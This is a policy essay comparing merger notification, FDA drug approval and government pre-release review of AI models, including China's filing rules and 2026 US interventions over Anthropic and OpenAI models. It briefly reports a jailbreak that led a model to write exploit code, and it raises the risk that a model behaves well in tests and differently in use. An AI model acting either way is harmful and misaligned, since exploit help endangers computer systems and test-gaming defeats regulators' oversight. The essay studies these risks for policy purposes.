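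The FTC's preliminary count of reported deals rose from 202 in October 2026 to 260 in November (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*).

### What happened when small deals became exempt

In late 2000 Congress raised the reporting threshold from roughly $10–15 million to $50 million, effective February 2001. According to *Stealth Mergers* (2024), the argument for exempting small deals is that they are unlikely to harm competition, so exempting them saves money and avoids delay. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) used the change to study what happens when the government stops receiving notice.

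Using data on more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011, Wollmann compared "newly exempt" deals, which companies had to report only before 2001, with larger "never exempt" deals, which they had to report throughout. Within each group, he separated horizontal mergers, in which buyer and target were in the same industry, from all others. Horizontal mergers are the most likely to reduce competition, so companies planning them had the most to gain from avoiding review.

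The estimate comes from a "triple difference". If ΔH is the change in the logarithm of the yearly number of horizontal mergers after 2001, and ΔN is the same for other mergers, then:

effect = (ΔH − ΔN) for newly exempt deals − (ΔH − ΔN) for never exempt deals

The first bracket removes anything that affected all small deals equally, such as a recession. Subtracting the second removes any shift towards horizontal mergers that also occurred among large deals, leaving the extra growth in small mergers between companies in the same industry.

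The *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) gives the yearly averages, from which the last row here follows.

| Yearly average | Newly exempt, 1994–2000 | Newly exempt, 2002–2011 | Never exempt, 1994–2000 | Never exempt, 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |
| Investigations per 100 mergers | 7.5 | 0.8 | 18.6 | 19.7 |

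The agencies kept investigating about one in five large mergers, but the investigation rate for newly exempt mergers fell by 90%. (The figure of 12 is partly an estimate, because Wollmann had to double the Justice Department's count to allow for the FTC.) Newly exempt deals also included about 324 more horizontal mergers a year than expected from the comparison groups. In robustness checks, the relative increase was about 21% without deals above $150 million and about 25% without software companies. The total number of small mergers fell over the period, so the increase reflected a shift towards buying competitors and not a general boom.

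This is close to a direct test of what notice with a waiting period achieves, because little else changed. The amendment did not change the Clayton Act's test for an unlawful merger, and the agencies could still sue over any merger, reported or not. Congress also changed the filing fees, but the fees were tiny compared with the value of the deals. If the power to sue afterwards were a good substitute for advance notice, investigations of small mergers should have continued at about the old rate.

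However, the amendment removed the notice and the wait together, so the study can't show how much each one contributed. A follow-up paper by Wollmann, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, suggests that information mattered a great deal. It covers deals whose price the companies had not made public, which make up about 60% of all deals and which the first study left out. Horizontal mergers rose in this group too. Companies that no longer had to notify the government also told the public less. Deals with undisclosed prices rose by nearly 50% relative to deals with disclosed ones, which fits advice from law firms that publicity could alert the authorities to an exempt deal.

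Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the threshold changed merger activity but disputes that Wollmann's study shows harm. The industry codes Wollmann used are much broader than real markets, so two companies with the same code may not compete at all. In 52 of 80 cartel cases from the 1970s, the industry was at least 100 times larger than the market the cartel appeared to affect. Some of the extra mergers may also have been beneficial ones that companies had avoided because of the cost or the risk of a mistaken challenge. Blocked mergers were too rare (13 a year before the change and nine after) to show whether the agencies missed many they would have stopped. Wollmann had conceded that the results did not by themselves favour one threshold over another.

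Wollmann's study of kidney dialysis clinics answers part of this objection. Patients need treatment several times a week and go to clinics near home, so it is much easier to tell which clinics compete. About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and only around half of these changes were reportable. The FTC forced the buyer to give up the clinic in nearly 90% of reportable acquisitions that would have created highly concentrated local markets, but in almost none of the exempt ones, even where the purchase created a local monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by two percentage points from 86%, and the share hospitalized rose by four points from 64%.

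Wollmann estimates that making every dialysis merger reportable would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits for $10 million in extra agency costs. The calculation assumes that exempt deals would have faced the same enforcement as reported ones, and it leaves out the companies' filing costs. The estimated benefits exceed the costs by so much that moderate errors would not reverse the result. But dialysis is unusual because markets are very local and Medicare sets most prices, so clinics compete on quality.

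Later work on the threshold broadly supports the shift that Wollmann found. *The Hart‑Scott‑Rodino Act at Fifty* (2026) links the 2001 change to more purchases within the same industry and more purchases by repeat buyers. But an abstract of the same research also describes a shift towards larger deals, and very different responses in manufacturing and services, which suggests that the change did not affect all sectors in the same way.

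### How much a notice should demand

A thin filing limits what the agencies can learn in 30 days. The FTC estimated that the original form took companies an average of 37 hours to prepare. In 2023 it proposed a version that would have taken 144 hours. The final rule, adopted in October 2024, reduced this to 105 hours, a figure that the trade association ACT cites in *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026). The new form, which took effect on 10 February 2025, required companies to describe their supply relationships, products in development, recent acquisitions and the people able to influence the merged company.

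Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce had already sued in Texas, and on 12 February 2026 Judge Kernodle struck down the rule. The HSR Act lets the FTC demand information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging a merger, and the judge read this to mean that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs. The government put the added cost at $139.3 million a year. The judge found that the FTC had not identified one illegal merger in the old form's 46 years that the new form would have prevented. He also rejected the claim that the form would save staff time, because 92% of filers never face an investigation and would pay for information that nobody needed.

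The FTC appealed, arguing that the judge had wrongly demanded evidence of an actual harmful merger that the extra information would have stopped, according to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026). The complaint is fair, because an agency can't easily list the mergers it failed to notice, and the lack of a list is weak evidence that there weren't any. The costs also look small for each deal. Spread over about 2,000 deals a year, $139.3 million comes to roughly $70,000 per deal, while the average deal is worth about $1.3 billion.

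The judge made a stronger point in asking why the agency couldn't get the same information through better-targeted second requests. The HSR system is designed to collect a little information from every filer and much more from a few. The FTC answers that it needs a reasonable first filing to know which companies to ask for more, and it has made that argument under both parties. Andrew Ferguson, who voted for the rule as a Republican commissioner, now chairs the FTC and has defended the rule in court.

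In March 2026 an appeals court refused to keep the new form in force during the appeal, so the agencies went back to the old one, though they still accept the new form from companies that prefer it. They have since asked for public comment on another revision. If an AI notification law leaves the contents of a notice to an agency, a court may likewise ask the agency to prove that each addition is worth its cost, and a new AI regulator would have far less experience to cite than the FTC did.

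### From mergers to models

The case for a waiting period before a merger is that mergers are hard to undo. Publishing a model's weights is even harder to undo, since a court can at least order a merged company to sell a business. The case is weaker for a model offered only through an API, because the developer can switch it off, although that won't reverse a cyberattack the model has already helped someone carry out.

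The small number of frontier developers also supports the comparison. The merger agencies sort through about 2,000 deals a year to find the few that matter, whereas an AI authority with a high compute threshold would receive far fewer notices and could look closely at each one. An AI authority could also use a fixed deadline, but the right length is hard to choose and can become outdated. Lina Khan, the FTC's previous chair, argued that Congress had set the 30-day wait when mergers were fewer and simpler, and a 2022 bill would have extended it to 120 days.

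The comparison is weaker once the review begins. A merger closes on a particular date, and most of the evidence about it, such as sales figures and internal plans, already exists when the companies file. A developer may update a model or connect it to new tools a month after release. If every change required a new notice and another 30 days, developers would spend much of the year waiting. If only the first version required notice, the authority might review a model quite different from the one people ended up using. Much of the evidence about a model also has to come from tests that someone must design and run before the deadline.

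The most important difference is that the FTC can challenge a merger in court under a statutory test that judges have applied for more than a century. The state AI laws set no such standard, and the European Commission has little precedent for deciding when a model's risk justifies ordering it off the market. The deterrence that Wollmann found depends on companies expecting to lose if they propose an unlawful merger. An AI developer that files a notice and waits 30 days has a similar reason to hold back a dangerous model only if the authority could show, within that time, that releasing it would break the law.

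## Prior approval: how drug regulation moved from notice to permission

American drug law requires a company to persuade the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, whereas in merger control the government has to persuade a judge that a deal is unlawful. Congress built the drug system in two steps, each after a disaster. A 1938 law created a waiting period much like the one for mergers, and a 1962 law began requiring permission.

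### Sixty days to object

Under early drug law, companies did not have to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, a paper on whether AI regulators could copy the FDA, note that a 1906 Act let federal officials inspect drugs already on the market and remove them.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people in 15 states, according to the medical reference StatPearls. According to *Certified Safe*, nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma had reported deaths. The FDA then sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve what was left.

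Congress argued over a new drug bill from 1933 until it passed the Act in 1938, a process that Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, calls "a campaign of attrition". The Act (US Congress, 1938) barred companies from selling a new drug across state lines until an application for it became "effective". The company had to submit full reports of its safety tests, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government refused it or postponed the effective date, which could be no later than 180 days after filing. A company that filed on 1 March and heard nothing could start selling on 30 April.

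The company therefore won by default if the government did not respond, but it still bore the burden of proof. The government could refuse an application because the company's tests were inadequate, or because it had "insufficient information to determine whether such drug is safe", without showing that the drug would hurt anyone. An AI law with a waiting period would have to settle separately who wins if the agency does not respond and who has to prove what.

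### Thalidomide and the incomplete application

Thalidomide was a sedative that German pharmacies sold without prescription from 1957, and doctors in many countries recommended it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, including missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. Supervisors at the FDA expected a sleeping pill to be "a very easy one", so they gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before.

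Under the procedure Kelsey describes in a memoir published by the FDA, a drug went on the market after 60 days if the agency had no objection or forgot the deadline. Staff sent a reminder on day 59, and Kelsey had heard that one drug had already reached the market because the agency missed the deadline. A dissatisfied reviewer could declare the application incomplete and list what was missing. The company then had to resubmit, which restarted the 60 days. The historian John Swann says in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) that this happened several times with thalidomide.

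A chemist, a pharmacologist and Kelsey each found problems with the application. It contained about 30 doctors' reports, most of which Kelsey considered closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking the drug for a long time. She wanted to know what nine months' exposure might do to a fetus if a few months' use could do that to an adult. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do a further study, but it offered to put a warning on the label.

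Nobody at the FDA had predicted that the drug would cause missing limbs. Kelsey writes that the objections were "really on theoretical grounds", since the company had no evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. On 30 November 1961, Merrell told the agency that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug. Merrell withdrew its own application in March 1962.

The review had lasted 18 months, about three times the longest wait the statute allowed for a single application. By repeatedly calling the application incomplete, the FDA had turned a waiting period into something close to prior approval. But this depended on the reviewer. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* quotes the historian Cheryl Warsh, who says Merrell's representative had enjoyed long lunches with other FDA staff at a time when "everything just kind of got passed". The agency had only about a dozen medical officers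 for new drugs, some of them half-time, and an overworked one might have missed the 60-day deadline. Smithsonian Magazine points out that Kelsey was too new to have a backlog.

The delay also worked because evidence arrived during it, from children in countries that had allowed the drug to be sold. If an AI authority holds a model for months and nobody tests it, the authority may learn nothing in that time.

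### Thousands of patients before approval

Thalidomide reached American patients even though the FDA kept it out of pharmacies. The 1938 Act exempted drugs meant only for investigation by qualified experts, and companies did not have to tell the agency about their trials. Merrell gave Kelsey a list of 30 or 40 investigators, but it had supplied more than 1,000 doctors and had told some of them that sales would start soon and that keeping records was not very important. Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that the doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of whom were pregnant.

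The FDA identified 17 affected births in the United States, and in about half of them the mother had gotten the drug abroad. Kelsey thought the true number could be higher, because the survey would have missed miscarriages and stillbirths.

The missing names also slowed the recall. Merrell's first warning letters, in December 1961, went only to a limited group of investigators. The FDA asked for the full list of investigators only on 11 April 1962, after Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had examined affected children in Germany, showed Kelsey and a colleague the evidence. Merrell reported that the recall was complete on 20 July, nearly eight months after the German withdrawal.

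Thalidomide is therefore weaker evidence for prior approval than its fame suggests. Kelsey used the waiting period to stop the sale. The rule that failed was the one for use before sale, which required neither notice nor a wait. An AI law that applies only at public release would leave a similar gap, since a developer can use the model internally or share it with selected partners before then. One of the models in the Hugging Face hack had not been released at all.

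### What changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been pushing for stricter drug laws before most Americans had heard of thalidomide. News about the drug revived his bill, which had been losing momentum, and Congress passed it unanimously. Under the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, drug applications no longer took effect by default but needed government approval.

| | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
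| Time limit | 60 days, which the government could extend to 180 | 180 days to approve or offer a hearing, or longer if both sides agree |
| If the government misses it | The company may sell the drug | The company still may not sell the drug |
| What the company must show | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| Before trials in humans | No notice to the government | The government may require reports of animal tests and other preclinical work |
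| If danger appears after sale begins | The government may suspend the application after offering a hearing | It may suspend approval at once if there is an "imminent hazard" |

The company now had to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the amendments defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. Doctors' testimonials would not meet that test. Drugs whose applications had already taken effect stayed on the market because Congress treated those applications as approved.

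The rules on trials responded most directly to what had gone wrong with thalidomide. Companies now had to get signed commitments from investigators, keep records and report results. The FDA's survey of Merrell's doctors had found that many patients did not know they were taking an experimental drug, so Senator Jacob Javits added a requirement that doctors get patients' consent. Doctors could go without it if they thought getting it was not feasible or was against the patient's interests.

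The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was effective as a sleeping pill. Critics argued that the requirement would discourage drug development and raise prices. But it gives the FDA evidence of a drug's benefits to weigh against its risks, since a side effect that is unacceptable in a sleeping pill may be tolerable in a cancer treatment. *Certified Safe* proposes that AI developers be required to demonstrate safety, but not usefulness. The regulator could therefore refuse a model because of a small risk without any measure of the benefits the public would lose.

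### From the first trial to full approval

The present system still uses notice for the first human trials of a drug, but adds a waiting period and a power to stop them. To start human trials, a company files an Investigational New Drug application, which includes its animal data, manufacturing methods, trial plans and the names of the investigators. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". Investigators may not give anyone the drug before then. Trials that use an exception from informed consent are riskier for patients' rights, so the FDA must authorise them in writing before they begin.

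The number of people exposed to the drug then grows in stages. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, Phase 1 trials usually involve 20 to 80 people and look mainly at side effects and how the body handles the drug. Phase 2 trials test whether the drug works, usually in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 trials involve several hundred to several thousand people and gather enough evidence to weigh benefits against risks. Companies must supply more detail as the trials grow, and if the trials succeed, they apply for approval to sell the drug.

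An AI developer could copy this by giving a new model to a few dozen testers, then hundreds of customers, then everyone. But a small drug trial limits the damage because a bad drug mainly hurts the people who take it. Carpenter and Ezell warn that AI risks can spread beyond the user, and a model with only 50 users could still help one of them attack thousands of computers. The developer would have to control what testers can do with the model as well as the number of testers.

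After approval, companies must report side effects, and the FDA can require more trials, change the label or withdraw the drug, partly because some dangers appear only in wider use. The agency also offers accelerated approval, mostly for serious diseases. This lets a drug onto the market based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company must then confirm the benefit in a later trial. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some fields the FDA now approves most or all new drugs based on such signs, though experts still disagree about whether that is wise.

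Drug companies are slow to finish the follow-up studies they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of 85 such studies, promised for drugs approved in 2008 by both ordinary and accelerated routes. Five years later, companies had completed 26 and submitted eight for review. Once a product is on sale, the company has less to gain from finishing a study that might count against it. A provisional approval for an AI model should probably expire on a fixed date unless the developer supplies the missing evidence.

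### Four routes for changing an approved drug

A drug company may alter the recipe, the factory or the label after approval. In a rule that carried out part of a 1997 law, the FDA (2004) set out how companies must report such changes. The current version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, has four routes. (An NDA is a New Drug Application, the request for permission to sell.)

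| Route | Possible harm to the product | Example | When the company may sell the changed drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Substantial | A manufacturing change that may affect the drug's impurities | After the FDA approves it |
| 30-day notice | Moderate | Replacing equipment for certain protein drugs with a different design | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless it objects |
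| Immediate notice | Categories the FDA selects | A stronger safety warning on the label | As soon as the FDA receives the notice |
| Annual report | Minimal | Less of an ingredient used only for colour | At once; the company reports it later |

These correspond closely to prior approval, notice with a waiting period, advance notice and after-the-fact notification. One agency uses all four for the same product, which suggests that a government doesn't have to choose one form for a whole industry.

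The company assesses the change and picks a route, but the FDA can overrule it. If the agency decides within 30 days that a change the company classed as moderate is major, the company must wait for approval. If the agency rejects a change after the changed drug is already on sale, it can order the company to stop distributing that drug. Companies can also ask the FDA to approve in advance a plan for testing a type of change, including which results will count as acceptable. An approved plan may allow later changes of that type to take a lighter route.

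This could avoid requiring a new 30-day wait for every AI update. A developer might need permission to remove a major safeguard and have to give 30 days' notice before connecting a model to powerful new tools. It could tighten a filter immediately and list small speed improvements in an annual report. However, it is hard to predict which changes will have small effects. A drug company can measure purity and strength after it changes a factory, but a developer that fine-tunes a model for one task may also change the model's behavior on others. An AI regulator would need agreed tests before it could safely let companies classify their own updates.

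### Could an AI regulator work like the FDA?

Carpenter and Ezell argue that mandatory tests and a regulator's veto strengthen each other, because companies test more carefully when their product can't go on sale without good results. Drug companies also make much of their profit from new drugs, so they have reason to stay on good terms with an agency whose permission they will need again. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for such a system exist yet in AI, though they don't call it impossible.

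*Certified Safe*, published the same year, is more optimistic and bases its scheme mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. It cites a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count predates the January 2025 collision near Washington, which killed 67 people. It also excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people aboard a model the agency had certified. The MAX updated an older design, and new flight-control software played a part in both crashes, which illustrates how prior approval can fail when a regulator pays too little attention to what has changed.

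**Defining the product.** A drug's active molecule is the same for every patient, so the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of them. An AI model is harder to define because its developer can retrain it, and another company can change it or build it into software that lets it act on its own. *Certified Safe* proposes attaching permission to the planned training run, and then to stated conditions of use. Very few companies can afford such runs, so the regulator would have few models to follow. The European Commission's life-cycle rule for later versions also offers a workable boundary for the product. Neither approach does much about outsiders who modify published weights. But the problem looks manageable for a model that stays on its developer's servers, especially if different kinds of changes follow different regulatory routes.

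**Deep uncertainty about harm.** FDA reviewers know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and trials are usually large enough to estimate how often they happen. Nobody has a comparable list of AI catastrophes or a record from which to calculate their probability. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and AI testers can likewise miss a danger they have not imagined.

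*Certified Safe* acknowledges that it would be a major challenge to list every safety requirement for a model. The thalidomide case suggests a partial answer. Kelsey did not have to foresee the actual injury, because the company had to supply evidence of safety and had not done so. But the same rule could block every AI model if the regulator demanded proof against every imaginable disaster. Carpenter and Ezell caution that a horrifying scenario does not by itself justify the strictest response. Ziosi and colleagues' 2026 proposal to verify companies' disclosures would gather evidence before anyone sets a pass mark, but it would give the public less protection in the meantime.

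**Risks before release.** Thieves can copy the weights of an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug can usually sit on a shelf without much danger. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would also have to approve large training runs or the data centres where they take place. *Certified Safe* would require approval for training runs, with security measures agreed before they start. It also lists secret internal use among its main enforcement problems. The Hugging Face hack in 2026 strengthened the defenders' case but also showed that safety testing can itself be dangerous. The drug-trial rule seems the most useful part of FDA practice to borrow here. Developers would submit a plan for a hazardous test, including how they would contain the model, and wait a fixed time in case the authority objects.

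The FDA could demand controlled trials because doctors and statisticians had spent decades working out how to run them. AI evaluation had no such common method in 2024, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that a model might learn to behave well in tests and differently in use. The regulator may also never see some of the developer's own results. *Certified Safe* largely accepts these problems, so it treats better evaluations as urgent work to do before approval begins. OpenAI's 2026 proposal would make government evaluation compulsory but the results non-binding. That could help officials develop reliable tests without letting a flawed test block a good model, but OpenAI also has an obvious interest in keeping the final decision for itself.

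The defenders' weakest point is the lack of a test that a safe model will pass and a dangerous one will fail. Without one, an agency with a prior approval rule will either approve almost everything or hold up models for reasons it can't justify. Notice, security requirements and an emergency stop power would still be possible, because none of them depends on a general measure of safety.

Carpenter and Ezell think lighter rules may teach regulators how to write stricter ones, as happened with drugs over most of a century. They also see a limit to learning this way, because the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from. By contrast, Congress was able to change drug law the year after sulfanilamide killed about 100 people.

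## Government review of AI models before release

China requires companies to get official clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public, although it calls the procedure "filing". The United States has no such law, but in the summer of 2026 its government forced one company to switch off two models and persuaded another to hold a model back.

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

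China in effect requires prior approval for public generative AI services, although its written rules resemble after-the-fact notification. Article 17 of the 2023 generative AI measures borrows its filing procedure from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules give a provider ten working days after launch to file, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) then has 30 working days to process complete papers. In practice, the CAC runs a separate and more demanding filing for generative models, and providers wait for clearance before they launch. If the CAC doesn't respond, the service stays closed. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the CAC had cleared it.

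A provider applies through the CAC's provincial office, submitting its security assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. A technical document of February 2024, which has since become a national standard, set pass marks. The bank had to hold at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from incitement to overthrow the state to discrimination. Testers drew 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, so a company could not pass by making its model refuse everything.

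The CAC counted 302 services that had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Chinese lawyers commonly tell clients to allow several months for the filing. An app that only calls a model the CAC has already cleared needs a simpler registration with the local office. The CAC names the services that pass but not those it rejects, so outsiders can't calculate a rejection rate.

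Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model of any size, use it internally or sell it abroad without filing under these rules. China has shown that a government can make hundreds of AI services wait for permission without stopping the industry. But its tests mainly check whether a model's answers are acceptable, which is much easier to test than whether the model could help cause a catastrophe.

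### Testing by agreement in the United States

The US government began reviewing AI models before release under contracts with their developers. According to MeriTalk, CAISI announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

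Companies often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the model could do for someone who got around those safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The stated aims are shared information and "voluntary product improvements". CAISI still had no power to block a release.

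### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about it. President Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony because he thought the text might get in the way of America's lead over China.

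According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), the rejected draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to partners, and some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

Under the White House order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Testing capabilities avoids the imprecision of a threshold based on training compute, but a developer can't be sure that the order covers its model until someone has tested it.

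The order places the 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Press reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release. If a developer gave officials access on 1 September, partners might get the model on 1 October and the public some time later. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last.

The order's disclaimer of licensing provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which would include export controls. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that felt compelled to wait could not sue under the disclaimer.

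Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the order as a step in the right direction. But he told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic, which was already in a legal dispute with it over a Pentagon contract.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: stopped after release

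On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive barring foreign nationals from two of its models. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

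The concern was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had induced Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7.

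Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found only risks that other public models already posed. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the ban. The government may have known something it could not disclose. On the public evidence, though, the ban looks like a mistake, and it affected a product that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

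The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, alongside Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. After release, the government learned of something another company had found. Even with review before release, the government would still have needed a way to respond to later evidence, just as the FDA still needs reports of side effects after it approves a drug.

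On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a group of approved American organisations, while Fable 5 stayed off. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes more sense if officials were willing to trust a short list of known users than if they were worried about the model itself. The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly 19 days after the shutdown.

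Anthropic got its model back after adding a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also increased the number of harmless coding requests that were blocked. The company promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had also agreed to collaborate on future releases and to report malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

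### GPT-5.6: held back before release

OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before the Fable 5 shutdown, and it showed the White House the model's abilities before launch. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to limit the launch to government-approved partners. According to Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios's source said that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. The officials don't seem to have pointed to any particular flaw.

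The limited launch began on 26 June with about 20 customers. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing a source, reported that by 7 July the administration had given the go-ahead for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and praised the government's technical abilities. Altman did not say what the changes were, so outsiders cannot judge whether the wait made the model safer.

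The wait lasted 13 days, but the government may not have caused all of it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the limited preview to the government's request, but also gives the company's own uncertainty about the model's cyber abilities as a reason for a phased release.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
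| What officials had to go on | Earlier tests of the safeguards, then Amazon's findings | A preview of the model's abilities, then CAISI's tests |
| Power used | Export-control directive | A request, with no legal order |
| Reason given | A security concern, not detailed in the letter | "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source |
| Time without general access | 12 June to 1 July | 26 June to 9 July |
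| Who could use it meanwhile | Nobody, then approved organisations (Mythos 5 only) from 26 June | About 20 approved customers |

The later intervention did less damage, mainly because it came before many customers could have come to depend on the model. In the earlier one, Anthropic's customers lost a working product within hours. But the earlier intervention responded to a specific finding, which Anthropic could examine, dispute and fix. When a request is based on general capability, a developer can't easily tell when it has done enough.

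### Had voluntary review become approval?

When Fable 5 returned, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. A week later, a White House official objected to Axios's report that OpenAI had received a green light. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and insisted that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

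Legally, this was probably true of OpenAI. It was plainly untrue of Anthropic in June, since the company could not lawfully have kept serving foreign users. Export controls are legally separate from the voluntary review, as the White House could point out, but a developer deciding whether to refuse a request has to consider everything the government could do to it. OpenAI received its request within two weeks of seeing its main rival shut down.

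Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the result as a soft compliance system. She argues that a developer has no room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk, according to Gao (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Companies also face milder pressure to take part. The order threatens no penalty for staying out, but companies that do may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a client memo by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden.

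None of this proves that officials threatened OpenAI. In a letter on 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration what legal authority it relies on when it tells a company to change a model, including when it raises the prospect of export controls (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They evidently suspected that this had happened but didn't know.

The senators also wanted the criteria for imposing and lifting restrictions, the names of the officials who decide, and a procedure for companies to receive notice, present technical evidence and appeal. Most of this is normal in older systems such as drug approval and merger review. Frances Kelsey told the drug company Merrell what was missing from its thalidomide application, and the FTC must persuade a judge before it can block a merger. By contrast, Anthropic received a letter without details late on a Friday, and Congress has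 exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from most of the usual court review of agency decisions.

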